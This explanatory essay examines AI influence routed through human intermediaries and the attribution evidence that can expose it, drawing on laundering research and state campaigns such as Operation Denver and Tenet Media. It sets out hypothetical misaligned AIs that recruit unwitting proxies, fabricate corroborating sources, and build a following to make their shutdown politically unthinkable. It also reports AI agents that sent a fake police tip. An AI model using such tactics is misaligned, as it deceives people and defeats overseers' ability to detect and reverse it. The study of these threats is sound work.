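# AI influence routed through people: attribution, exposure and reversal

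## What it would mean for an AI to persuade through people

An AI system can influence people by talking to them, as a chatbot does, or by getting other people to do the talking. In the second case, the audience may never learn that an AI was involved. Suppose an AI system is trying to get a regulator to drop a rule on data centres. It hires a consultant by email, and the consultant briefs a civic group that already dislikes the rule. The group's director then argues against the rule at a meeting with the regulator, in her own words and with conviction, and the regulator drops it.

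The AI in this story is the principal, the party that directs a campaign and whose aims it serves. Principals are usually states or companies. The consultant and the civic group are intermediaries, because they carry the principal's message to an audience under their own names. An intermediary is witting if it knows who the principal is, and unwitting otherwise. The director is unwitting, and so is the consultant if he takes his client for an ordinary trade association. If he had set up the civic group himself with the AI's money, it would be a front organisation, a body that appears independent while a principal secretly controls or funds it. Information laundering means passing a message through a series of intermediaries, in phases that researchers have mapped, so that it gains legitimacy and its source is obscured.

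In the data-centre story, an AI chose the aim and picked the consultant but wrote none of what the regulator heard. AI authorship means that an AI system produced the words that the audience reads or hears. AI direction means that an AI system chose the aim, the messenger or the message, whoever produced the words. Some American election campaigns are the opposite case, because an AI writes the replies to voters and the campaign decides their purpose. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how some candidates in the 2026 midterms load approved speeches and press releases into AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which then text with voters. Marty Santalucia, a partner at one Democratic firm, puts its output this cycle at over 3 million messages and more than 35,000 conversations.

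A case from Israel falls in between. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, bought about 10,000 social media accounts and had AI agents run roughly 1,000 of them in the arguments around the Israeli election. According to Ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*, co-founder Maor Sellek said that the model itself picked the topics and the texts. Some posts backed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. Sellek called the project defensive research, while Meta, which removed most of the accounts, called it a probable coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts. If Sellek's description is right, the AI directed the message, but a company bought the accounts and started the agents, so an AI that directs a message is not necessarily the principal.

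Attribution is a justified finding about who the principal is, strong enough for others to act on. Investigators can look for content evidence in the message itself, in its wording, its style or a watermark (a hidden mark that a developer builds into an AI's output). They can also look for relational evidence outside the message, in payments, contacts, accounts, timing, logs and testimony. Even if the director's speech to the regulator contains no content evidence, the consultant's invoices are clear relational evidence.

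Detecting that an AI wrote something is not enough to identify who was behind it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI could see that the operators had used its chatbot, ChatGPT, to write and polish their material. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the company thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm.

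### Three situations that can look the same

A regulator who hears an AI's message from a human being could be at the end of three quite different arrangements.

In the best documented of them, a human principal uses AI as a tool. The same OpenAI announcement covered Russian operatives who used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. According to those reports, the operatives ran a sham think tank in Latin America and recruited researchers who interviewed experts and compiled studies without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found that the operatives also took credit for events they had not caused, but another of their claims has outside support. They said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such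 event took place, a Polish news report picked it up, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. Everyone in that chain after the operatives was a real person or a real news outlet. AI did rather little of the persuading, since producing fake material was a minority of its workload.

Automation can go much further without changing who the principal is. In The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, US officials and security researchers describe Iranian and Chinese campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts and filled them with posts, with little human involvement. They say the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, and drew nearly 80,000 followers. The agents did the work of a room full of staff,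 but the Iranian state remained the principal, and the officials traced the campaign to it.

Writers on AI risk worry about an AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the standard reason to expect this to involve people. An agent much more capable than humans, with bad objectives, would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over them, because power helps with almost any objective. The public record is thin and very recent. *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a New York Times report that agents created by the AI company Anthropic, acting on their own, tried to get into a range of government websites, filled out visa applications and sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Whatever lay behind it, a false tip is an attempt to make officers act on a story. But the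 agents sent it themselves rather than recruiting someone to deliver it, and the item gives no sign that it served a longer plan.

Some people sincerely champion what an AI told them. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) after long conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, which he called Maya (Crouse, 2025, *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*). The group claims three human members and seven AI members. It told The Guardian that it was created at the AIs' request, and Maya wrote all or part of many of its blog posts, according to Futurism's *Everybody Hurts*. UFAIR is open about all of this, but attribution is still difficult because a principal has aims and directs a campaign, and a chatbot that produces agreeable replies to one user at a time may have done neither. If so, an investigator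 could recover every conversation log and find no principal behind Samadi's sincere advocacy.

The evidence is spread very unevenly across these arrangements. Nearly everything investigators have established about front organisations, paid intermediaries and laundered stories concerns human principals, many of whom used no AI, so it applies to an AI principal only by analogy. The evidence on unintended aims comes from incidents with agents and from tests in which researchers gave an AI the chance to misbehave. The evidence on sincere champions comes from press accounts of groups like UFAIR and of users attached to particular models. Experiments on persuasion and disclosure are relevant to all three arrangements, because they measure how audiences react to a message or a label and mostly leave the sender unspecified.

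### Why discovery matters in accounts of AI takeover

In writing about AI risk, a takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold power over the future that people can no longer take back. Persuasion is an odd route to takeover because it leaves power in human hands. The regulator still has her office after the consultant's campaign succeeds. If she learns who paid for the campaign, she can reopen the rule, the civic group can disown its director's speech, and the company that runs the AI can shut it down. Detection-based reversal occurs when people undo influence because they learn that an AI, or manipulation by one, was behind it. An AI that depends on human goodwill is vulnerable to this in a way that an AI in control of its own power stations would not be.

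People must discover the influence early enough to remedy it. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date to watch is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. This could come years before anything that looks like a takeover, and discovering the influence after that point would do little to reduce the risk.

Several writers have described how an AI might gain power through human supporters, and they disagree about how much persuasive skill it would need. Kokotajlo (2020) is the most restrained. In *Persuasion Tools*, a post he labels speculation, he expects tools for persuasion to improve gradually while defences improve too, with a moderate decline in the public's ability to reason together. The discussion under the post considers a more extreme case, in which an AI persuades a group of people to do its bidding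 and the group conquers everyone else. The soldiers, managers and engineers are all human, so an onlooker sees one human faction beating the others. In a variant with no scheming AI, people use a persuasion tool on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs. That variant has no principal to discover, and in this respect it is more like UFAIR than the data-centre story.

The "memetic cocoon", an idea that circulates on the online forum LessWrong, involves an AI that can shape beliefs on a large scale but runs in a handful of data centres, where people could find it and turn it off. Seizing infrastructure would be too risky, so the AI would do better to build a wide base of human support first, perhaps a religious or political movement whose members prosper under its guidance. It would reach for physical power only once turning it off had become politically unthinkable. The idea's proponent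 rates it as very uncertain, and it requires AI progress to stall for some time at just the right level. Much of the support in this scenario is open, with followers who know that they are following an AI and whose number and loyalty protect it. Outsiders can find evidence of its influence, but by the time they become alarmed, too many people have a stake in its survival.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, describes persuasion that relies more on concealment. In its hypothetical example, a busy politician's AI assistant falsely reports that a long-serving adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report, which the AI fabricated, includes graphs that make his record on foreign policy look poor. Letters from constituents, some of them synthetic, demand action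 on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for the case against its own claim, it gives her the weakest counterarguments it can find. Half a dozen sources seem to corroborate the story, but all of them lead back in some way to the AI. She has no special reason to be suspicious, because the assistant has been right about so much else. The post claims only that an AI could bring people to believe things slightly outside the range of normal opinion, and it assumes systems that outperform humans at every task that can be done remotely.

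In the replies, one commenter objected that democracies already live with advisers of this kind. Technical experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and bring political biases to their advice, and politicians trust them too much or too little, which has been a problem but not a fatal one. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause about as much trouble, unless events became so hard to follow that decision makers had to defer on nearly everything. The author answered that biased human advisers have done limited damage because each could reach only a few decision makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves. A strong AI would reach many of them at once and would summarise the documents they rely on. The commenter granted that the temptation to defer to such a system would be large, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for it. That seems a fair point about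 the vignette, since the politician gives way much more because of the assistant's record than its eloquence.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that even less persuasive ability would be enough. An AI could back several human proxies and give more support to whichever ones made progress. Human political leaders have taken over countries before, the post argues, and an AI could help one do it again. The post opens with a friend's objection that societies adapt to new tricks and push back, and answers it with historical cases of people who seized power anyway. Its author too, however, expects that a superintelligent AI would have faster routes.

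### The argument in five parts

These scenarios share a line of reasoning about hidden influence, which has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI can enlist people to carry its message.
2. What reaches the audience shows no AI authorship.
3. Nothing else leads back to the AI.
4. Without attribution, the influence stays.

Therefore, routing influence through people defeats detection-based reversal. The conclusion gets its importance from a further assumption:

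5. Attribution would otherwise have undone the influence.

Premise 1 requires more than winning an argument in a chat window. The AI in the data-centre story had to find a consultant, hold his trust, pay him and keep him working until the meeting.

Premise 2 rules out content evidence, because either the director speaks in her own words or her rewriting has removed any marks the AI's draft carried. Premise 3 rules out all relational evidence, so a bank record, a server log or testimony from the consultant would refute it. An investigation that reached only the consultant would not refute it, because he is an intermediary and attribution means finding the principal.

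Influence can end for reasons unrelated to its source, so premise 4 is not true by definition. The regulator might read a better study, or a court might overturn her decision. Reporters might show that the civic group took secret money, and the group might lose its credibility even if they never learn whose money it was. Premise 4 holds only if none of these things happens, or if none of them is enough to end the influence.

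Premise 5 concerns what happens if the investigators succeed. Suppose the regulator learns the whole story, thinks it over, and still decides that the director was right about the rule. Then the AI gained nothing by hiding, because exposure would not have undone its influence. Premises 1 to 4 could all be true in such a case, so experiments on what people do after a disclosure matter as much to the argument as any technique for tracing a source.

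"Stays" in premise 4 also needs a time period. If the AI needed the rule not to be in force for six months, while builders finished a data centre that nobody would later tear down, an investigation that identified the AI in the seventh month would come too late to matter.

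## How information laundering hides a source

For premise 3 to hold, the chain of people between a principal and its audience has to remove everything that leads back to the principal. Researchers who study such chains borrow their vocabulary from money laundering. A criminal first puts dirty cash into a bank (placement), then moves it between companies, banks and countries until nobody can connect it with its owner (layering), and finally puts it into a business or investment that pays out money that looks legitimate (integration).

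*Online Information Laundering* (Meleshevich and Schafer, 2018) describes a counterpart to each phase of money laundering in Russian campaigns around the 2016 American election. In placement, a misleading story first appears on a website or social media account whose stated owner has no connection to the real one. Like shell companies, new fake accounts are cheap, anonymous and easy to abandon, but also easy to spot. Money launderers get round this by using shelf companies, registered years earlier, which may have a little real business behind them. Sellers of fake accounts likewise charge more for old ones. The Twitter account of "Jenna Abrams", opened in 2014, mixed inflammatory politics with apolitical chatter, and established publications often quoted it. In November 2017 Twitter linked the account to the Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-funded organisation in St Petersburg.

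Layering puts intermediaries between a claim's originator and the public. Some are people with no visible tie to the originator. Others are outlets that cite one another, each a little more respectable than the last, until a message-board rumour seems to come from a newsroom. Integration happens when trusted outlets, or large numbers of ordinary users, repeat the claim as their own. The false theory about the murder of Seth Rich, a Democratic Party employee, spread roughly this way. Russian state media do not seem to have invented it, but their coverage helped carry it from message boards to the conspiracy site InfoWars and later to Fox News.

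The analogy with money laundering is imperfect. Dollars are interchangeable, so once a launderer has mixed them with others, nobody can pick them out again. But each version of a story sits on a page with a date, a wording and often a link, and anyone can look for earlier versions without a court order. Laundered money also has to return to its owner eventually, and an investigator can wait for it there, whereas the principal of an influence campaign receives nothing that anyone could trace. Information laundering should therefore be easier to trace than money laundering through the middle of the chain, but harder to trace to the person who benefits.

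### One Danish column and 21 outlets

In *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region*, Carrasco Rodríguez (2020) turned the analogy with money laundering into a method for tracing real cases. She wrote it for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga. In her model, placement is when somebody first distorts a piece of information, on purpose or by accident. The original information can be honest journalism.

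One of her cases began on 8 October 2018, when the journalist Flemming Rose published an opinion piece in Berlingske, an old and respected Danish newspaper. The Danish government had proposed a law against helping foreign intelligence services to influence public opinion, and Rose thought it might restrict free speech. On 12 October InoSMI, a Russian state service that translates foreign articles, ran his piece in Russian under a new headline. It added an introduction claiming that Danes could go to prison for up to 12 years if their opinion of Russia differed from the government's. This step, the placement, changed the message but kept Rose as the apparent source.

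The next morning the state news agency RIA Novosti presented Rose's view as that of Berlingske itself, Denmark's oldest newspaper. Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, and South Front, a pro-Kremlin site, published English versions within hours. A Russian news site added that Danish residents could go to jail for contradicting the authorities during an election campaign. Two days after the placement, 21 outlets had carried a version of the story, and one man's worry about a bill was now being presented as evidence of a Western campaign against Russia. No Danish outlet took part, so any integration happened among readers of Russian, English and a few other languages, who were unlikely to look up the original.

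Carrasco Rodríguez lists eight techniques, three of which do the most to hide where a claim began. In a Potemkin village, several outlets endorse one another, so a reader who compares them finds agreement. In smurfing, a single operator publishes through several accounts or sites, much as money launderers split a large sum into many small deposits. For example, an author calling himself Mikhail Afonin posted the same article about Estonia on two Russian-language platforms at the same moment. The Woozle effect, named after the creature Winnie-the-Pooh hunts by following his own footprints, occurs when outlets repeat a fabricated or misleading citation until it looks like established evidence.

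She judges the Woozle effect most effective when combined with misappropriation, the use of accurate material in a misleading context. The quotation is real and the person quoted is trustworthy, so a fact-checker finds nothing false in it. The laundered versions often also omit the link to the original. "Effective" here means hard to unmask, since she did not test what readers came to believe.

### Putting the chain back together

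To decide whether two articles belong to the same chain, Carrasco Rodríguez uses five indicators:

- **Chronology:** they appeared at the same time or in close succession.
- **Structural similarity:** they are identical, or arrange the same information in the same way.
- **Authorship:** the same person wrote both.
- **Reference:** one cites or links to another suspect outlet.
- **Recurrence:** an outlet repeatedly shares articles from others that investigators already distrust.

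Structural similarity is content evidence, and the other four are mostly relational. All of them connect articles with other articles. In one Swedish case, two websites that never mentioned each other published the same text at the same time and gave the same contact email address. This is good evidence that they had a common operator, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, was paying.

She also sorts the outlets by how likely they are to have links with the Kremlin. Official media are funded by the Russian state. Pro-Kremlin media regularly publish pro-Kremlin material, sometimes their own, and researchers have found some link between them and the Kremlin or its outlets. Proxies regularly republish this material but don't produce any, and accidental actors republish it only occasionally. Nobody has investigated the motives of the outlets she calls proxies, so the label doesn't establish that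 they act on instructions or that their editors knowingly take part. TVNet, a mainstream Latvian portal that had about 10 million visits in August 2020, is listed as a proxy even though it has no commitment to pro-Kremlin content.

Carrasco Rodríguez and her collaborators interviewed national experts and searched in English, Russian and the local language. They applied the model to 52 cases and published 32, four each from Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden. The published cases contain 854 interventions by 570 actors. Some networks had only a handful of outlets, while the largest, which formed around a report of Russian special forces in Norway, had 108.

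These numbers cannot show how often laundering hides a source completely. A case qualified only if it involved official Russian media, although the published summaries list no such outlet for two of the Swedish cases. Journalists or fact-checkers had already exposed all four Danish cases. A chain that bypassed official outlets and that nobody had noticed was therefore unlikely to be in the sample. The study also left out the actors' motives and the effect on audiences. It shows how investigators can reconstruct a chain when it includes an outlet that the Russian state runs openly, such as Sputnik. Investigators tracing an AI principal with no acknowledged outlets would lack that reference point.

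### The KGB story about AIDS

Historians can trace one older case starting from its source, because some of the principal's own messages have survived. In July 1983 Patriot, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, printed a letter from someone it described only as a well-known American scientist and anthropologist. The letter claimed that researchers at Fort Detrick, a US Army laboratory in Maryland, had developed the AIDS virus as a biological weapon, and that the next experiments would take place in neighbouring Pakistan.

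According to Geissler and Sprinkle's *Disinformation squared* (2013), the KGB, the Soviet security service, reputedly founded the newspaper Patriot in 1962. Historians date the letter to either 16 or 17 July, and someone had handwritten the 16th on the copy that Geissler and Sprinkle obtained from an American official. In 1986 The Sunday Telegraph reported that Patriot had never published the letter.

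The KGB always preferred to place stories in non-Soviet media, according to LSE's *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda*, and the choice of an Indian paper fits that habit. But the letter did not produce the reaction its planners wanted in India, and East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) dates the next attempt to two years later.

On 7 September 1985 the KGB sent Bulgarian State Security a telegram asking for help with a campaign to convince foreigners that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that had got out of control. The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, named after the campaign's East German codename, quotes the telegram at length. As support, the KGB mentioned "facts" already published in the Indian press, which came from a letter in a newspaper it had reputedly set up itself. The telegram is the earliest conclusive proof of the campaign.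 Historians think the KGB probably began it in 1983, but they cannot check because the KGB's foreign intelligence archive has never been open to them.

Layering began in earnest on 30 October 1985, when the Soviet weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta published an article by Valentin Zapevalov that cited the Patriot letter. To Soviet readers, the story now appeared to come from an Indian newspaper and an American scientist. John Seale, a British doctor and former consultant at two London hospitals, had been warning about AIDS since 1983 but had thought the virus was natural. In December 1985 he began saying it might be a manufactured weapon, and on 26 December Moscow Radio presented his suspicion as a finding. Seale explained in a medical journal the following year that the Soviet articles had led him to take the idea seriously, which means Moscow had cited as independent support a man whose opinion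 its own press had helped to form.

In the same letter, Seale suggested that the virus might just as well have come from a laboratory in Moscow or Novosibirsk, so he was hardly speaking for the Soviet Union. An unwitting intermediary can be useful for a radio broadcast without sharing the principal's aims or even its version of the story.

Jakob Segal, a Soviet biologist who had retired in East Germany, supplied apparent scientific support. He argued that somebody had spliced the virus together from two others, one of which infects sheep. A brochure containing a study by Segal and his wife, Lilli, circulated in Harare in August and September 1986 at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly poorer states outside the two Cold War blocs. Newspapers in Africa and India repeated its claims. The Stasi, the East German security service, hinted to the Bulgarians that it had helped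 copy and distribute the brochure.

Researchers still disagree about whether Segal, the most important intermediary, knew he was helping an intelligence service. Geissler and Sprinkle found no evidence that the KGB influenced him, though they could not exclude it. They conclude that the Stasi did not direct his work and exaggerated its own role. The historians writing for the Wilson Center think he probably knew or guessed that he had been dealing with the Stasi. About 90 per cent of the files of the Stasi's foreign branch disappeared in 1989 and 1990, and historians cannot settle the question from those that remain.

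By then the official Soviet press could cite someone else as its authority. On 31 October 1986, a cartoon in Pravda, the Communist Party's daily paper, attributed the claim to "some Western researchers", as the cover of the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) shows. A U.S. Army War College account lists similar articles in 13 countries by the end of 1985, 50 in 1986 and 80 by July 1987, in more than 30 languages. *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987), which Bailey wrote while she was a State Department official, reported that the story had appeared in major newspapers in over 50 countries. These publication counts come from one side of the dispute and do not show how many readers believed the story.

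On 30 March 1987 the story reached the CBS Evening News, which drew on an Associated Press item, according to East Carolina University. The historian Douglas Selvage, interviewed for The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation "Denver"*, says American officials were unhappy that the presenter, Dan Rather, reported the Soviets' accusations without asking the government for a reply. Four years of laundering had got the story onto American television, but by that account Rather told his viewers that the accusation came from the Soviets. Many readers in Africa saw the same claim presented as the work of two scientists.

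American officials had been tracing and publicising the campaign through an inter-agency body, the Active Measures Working Group. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) credits the group with raising the political cost of Soviet disinformation. Secretary of State George Shultz confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, on 23 October 1987, and Moscow agreed that month to stop promoting the story. In 1992 the Russian intelligence service admitted the KGB's role.

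The story continued to circulate after the admission, and Sputnik's French service was still citing Segal in February 2018. Nicoli Nattrass, a researcher whom the Wilson Center quotes, describes a growing body of research finding that people in the United States and South Africa who hold AIDS conspiracy beliefs are less likely to get tested or keep to their treatment. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, and his health minister came to believe several such theories, including the one about Fort Detrick. Selvage cites an estimate that the resulting delay in treatment contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths.

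It is hard to say how much of this belief goes back to the KGB. Some gay Americans were already accusing their government of creating the virus in 1983, and Geissler and Sprinkle place the earliest identifiable contributors to the story in the West. According to Selvage, the KGB added the exact location. The Wilson Center historians therefore take the words "Fort Detrick" in a later version to suggest at least indirect KGB influence. If they are right, this content evidence has survived decades of retelling. It can show where a story came from, but not on whose behalf it is now being spread. The organisation of Lyndon LaRouche, a fringe American presidential candidate, spread its own Fort Detrick version, which blamed Soviet infiltrators.

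### When repetition is only repetition

Ten newspapers that print the same agency report within an hour would satisfy two of the five indicators, chronology and structural similarity. Carrasco Rodríguez calls this copying source magnification and does not count it as laundering unless somebody also distorts the content. Magnification can still mislead readers who take ten newspapers for ten separate confirmations, but if the agency's name is on each copy, they can tell where the report came from.

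The apparent source can also change without anyone planning it. In November 2018 the Austrian newspaper Krone Zeitung quoted an unnamed interior ministry official as saying that 20,000 armed migrants were trying to cross from Bosnia into Croatia. The UN refugee agency put the number of migrants in Bosnia at about 5,000. Within four days the mainstream Danish paper Jyllands-Posten had run the story, attributing the claim to "the Austrian government" instead of an unnamed official. Sputnik had also run it, but Carrasco Rodríguez found nothing to connect Sputnik with the Danish outlets. She still classes the episode as laundering, of a type in which Russian media are involved only by accident. Her classification is reasonable for studying how a falsehood gained authority, but someone trying to find whoever was behind the story could reconstruct the whole chain and find only careless editors.

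A think tank with an anonymous private donor is harder to judge. If its researchers choose their own questions, reach their own conclusions and would publish the same report whoever paid, then the report is theirs and the donor is not their principal, although readers might reasonably want to know who paid. If the donor dictated the conclusion, the think tank is laundering his message. The U.S. State Department described the Soviet Peace Committee as both funded and directed by the Soviet government, and the direction matters more here than the funding. An intermediate case is a donor who gives no instructions but picks the think tank because its researchers already agree with him, and hides his name so that their report will look disinterested. I would count that as laundering even if every researcher is sincere, because he chose the messenger and concealed the choice. Readers could not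 tell from the published report alone which of these three kinds of donor funded it.

The two accounts of laundering disagree about whether it includes true information. Carrasco Rodríguez's definition covers only false or deceitful information. Meleshevich and Schafer include the emails that hackers stole from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. American intelligence officials expressed high confidence that Russian intelligence had released them through two invented fronts, Guccifer 2.0 and DCLeaks, and indirectly through WikiLeaks. If the same emails had appeared on a Russian website, readers would have seen an attempt to sway an election and might have suspected forgery. The wider definition is better for studying hidden influence, because a genuine document can still mislead readers about who selected it and why it appeared when it did. This definition does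 not make every confidential source a launderer, because a newspaper that quotes an unnamed official tells its readers that it is withholding a name, and its editors are accountable for the decision to trust the official.

In laundering, unlike normal repetition, a principal arranges for others to carry the message, and the audience ends up with a false idea of who is behind it or how many independent sources support it. Published articles are often enough to show that the audience was misled, as in the Danish case. Proving the arrangement usually requires other evidence, such as the KGB's telegram to Sofia, which a historian first cited in 2009, some 24 years after the KGB sent it.

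## Recruited people and front organisations in state campaigns

The Russian outlets that reworked Flemming Rose's column could not start until he had written it. A principal that wants particular material at a particular time has to hire people to produce it or trick them into doing so. The principal then depends on people who can quit, ask questions or talk to reporters.

### What intermediaries know and what they supply

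Some intermediaries know the principal, and only they count as witting. Others know only the paymaster, the company or person who hires them, and believe it is what it claims to be. Still others don't realise that anyone is using them.

A recruit can know which company pays them without knowing who is behind it. La Patilla's *Cómo el escuadrón de matones rusos de Putin usó trabajadores mexicanos* (2023), a translation of an investigation by Insider, describes a recent graduate in Mexico City, whom it calls Carlos. In March 2020 he answered an advertisement for writers with fluent English, which gave a WhatsApp number and an encrypted email address but no company name. A Venezuelan woman interviewed him by video and sent him a contract with the address of a shared office in Germany. His manager, "Tom", claimed to be in Poland and never gave a surname. Carlos posted about current events on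 Instagram for the firm, Social CMS, and could not see how it would ever make money. He noticed that something was odd, but nothing he could see pointed to the firm's real boss, Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who founded the Internet Research Agency.

Intermediaries also differ in what they supply, whether a name that readers can look up, original work, an audience that already trusts them, or access to places where decisions are made. Access is the hardest to fake, because an invented influencer can't address a body such as the UN Human Rights Council. La Tercera's *Anthropic desarticula una campaña con IA para influir en la opinión pública* describes an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run about 300 invented influencers and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss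 one. He also had Claude write testimony for two people to use at a session of the council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates.

The table sets out what a principal gains and risks from each combination. The gain comes before the semicolon and the risk after it.

| What the intermediary supplies | Knows the principal | Knows only the paymaster | Knows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
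| A name | Lends it on request and helps to protect the secret; can also confess | Vouches sincerely for the front; may renounce it in public on learning the truth | Costs nothing if the front simply takes it; the owner can disown the front |
| Original work | Follows detailed instructions; drafts and messages record them | Writes new material that matches no older text; needs pay, editing and a cover story | Saves the front the cost of writing; anyone can find the copied original |
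| An audience | Promotes a chosen story on a chosen day; loses followers if they find out | Brings followers who trust its independence; expects high fees and control over content | Publishes for free; chooses what to run and can delete it |
| Access | Pursues the principal's aims in private meetings; risks prosecution as an undeclared agent | Lobbies in good faith; officials may ask who is paying | Carries out a forged instruction; a call to the real authority exposes the forgery |

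A principal can give more exact instructions to people who know more, but those people can also tell an investigator more. Many fronts therefore inform only a few people at the top, as the CIA did in student and cultural groups it secretly funded during the Cold War.

### Peace Data

Peace Data looked like a small left-wing news site. In 2020 it recruited freelance writers through Guru, an online freelance marketplace, and by direct message on Twitter. Jack Delaney, an American who accepted, described the approach in The Guardian that September. Reuters reported fees of up to $75 an article. The editors who commissioned pieces, answered messages and paid the writers were invented, and their profile photographs were computer-generated.

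Graphika, a company that analyses social media networks, examined the site in *IRA Again: Unlucky Thirteen* (2020). The site had published more than 500 articles in English, and others in Arabic, on subjects such as war, corruption and abuses of power. Only about 5 per cent of the English articles dealt directly with that year's American election. The freelancers wrote under their own names, so a reader who looked up a byline could find a real person with a career.

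Peace Data reached few readers. About 14,000 accounts followed its Facebook pages, and only around 200 of those followed the English page. After a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages on 1 September 2020. Twitter suspended five accounts. Facebook attributed the network to people associated with past activity by the Internet Research Agency. Peace Data denied this and soon stopped publishing.

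The operators had obtained names and original work for very little money from writers who knew only the front that paid them. But every writer had correspondence with the editors and a record of being paid, and none had a reason to protect an employer that had lied to them. Several spoke to reporters within days. They could describe the front in detail but not who was behind it. Facebook and the FBI linked it to the Internet Research Agency.

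### Tenet Media

Tenet Media, a company in Tennessee, spent much more to recruit people who already had large followings on YouTube and elsewhere. It launched in November 2023 with six right-wing commentators, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson.

On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Prosecutors charged Konstantin Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva with conspiring to launder money and to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. The Justice Department listed both defendants as at large. The indictment did not name the company, but the details matched Tenet, and reporters identified it the same day. The next three paragraphs describe what prosecutors alleged, which no trial has yet tested.

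The recruitment relied on a fictitious investor, Eduard Grigoriann, whom the commentators knew as a wealthy European banker paying for their work. When one commentator wanted to know more about him, the founders passed on an invented profile. According to prosecutors, the founders knew he was not the real backer and called their backers "the Russians" in private messages. The indictment did not charge the founders.

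RT sent the company nearly $10 million, about 90 per cent of its bank deposits, through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. One transfer was labelled as a payment for iPhones. One commentator's contract provided for $400,000 a month, plus a signing bonus, for four videos a week. Another commentator received $100,000 a video. The company posted nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube alone.

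Afanasyeva, using false names in the company's online chat, asked staff to post particular clips. One showed an American commentator admiring a Russian supermarket, and a producer complained that it felt like "overt shilling" before agreeing to post it. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, for which Islamic State had claimed responsibility, she wanted coverage that blamed Ukraine and the United States. But most of the videos dealt with disputed American issues such as immigration and inflation. Prosecutors thought these videos served Russia's interest in deepening American divisions.

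YouTube took down Tenet's channel within a day or so, and the company closed. Pool, Rubin and Johnson said that they had been deceived and had kept control of their own shows. The indictment also treats the commentators as deceived about the source of the money. Their claim to have kept control may well be largely true too. If it is, they were expressing opinions they already held, and a viewer could have studied the videos for months and found very little evidence of Russian involvement in them. The alleged evidence was in bank transfers and chat messages. It is unclear what RT got for its money, since many viewers would have watched the same commentators anyway.

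### Dark Clark and the Social Research Center

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, uses the name Dark Clark for the Russian campaign in Latin America in which operatives ran a sham think tank called the Social Research Center (SRC). The operatives invented its head, "Mia Clark".

As Clark, they hired, paid and directed researchers, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The SRC's stated subject was relations between India and Latin America. Its employees interviewed experts in the region and wrote up the results for its website, where OpenAI identified more than 60 articles, many with original research. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* quotes OpenAI's view that the staff worked "in good faith"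 and did not know who employed them. Their position was much like that of the Peace Data freelancers. KJZZ reports that OpenAI made a similar comparison, to a 2020 operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency.

OpenAI learned about the SRC chiefly because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The same people falsely took credit for other events, so they could have been claiming somebody else's think tank. OpenAI nevertheless judged that the group probably controlled the SRC and did not just work for it or observe it. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI based this judgment on passages about wage scales and about whom to hire and fire. Outsiders would rarely know such things, and a boss who could check the payroll would be hard to fool about them. The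 inference seems sound, although a bank record would be stronger evidence.

The think tank was only one part of the campaign. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) dates the Peruvian episode to May 2026, when the operators claimed to have written to schools from a false address in the name of Lima's Regional Directorate of Education. By the operators' account, some schools held the events featuring Stepan Bandera and sent back photographs. After the Peruvian and Polish press covered one of the events, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters. The schools, journalists and politician all made real contributions to the campaign without knowing that anyone was using them.

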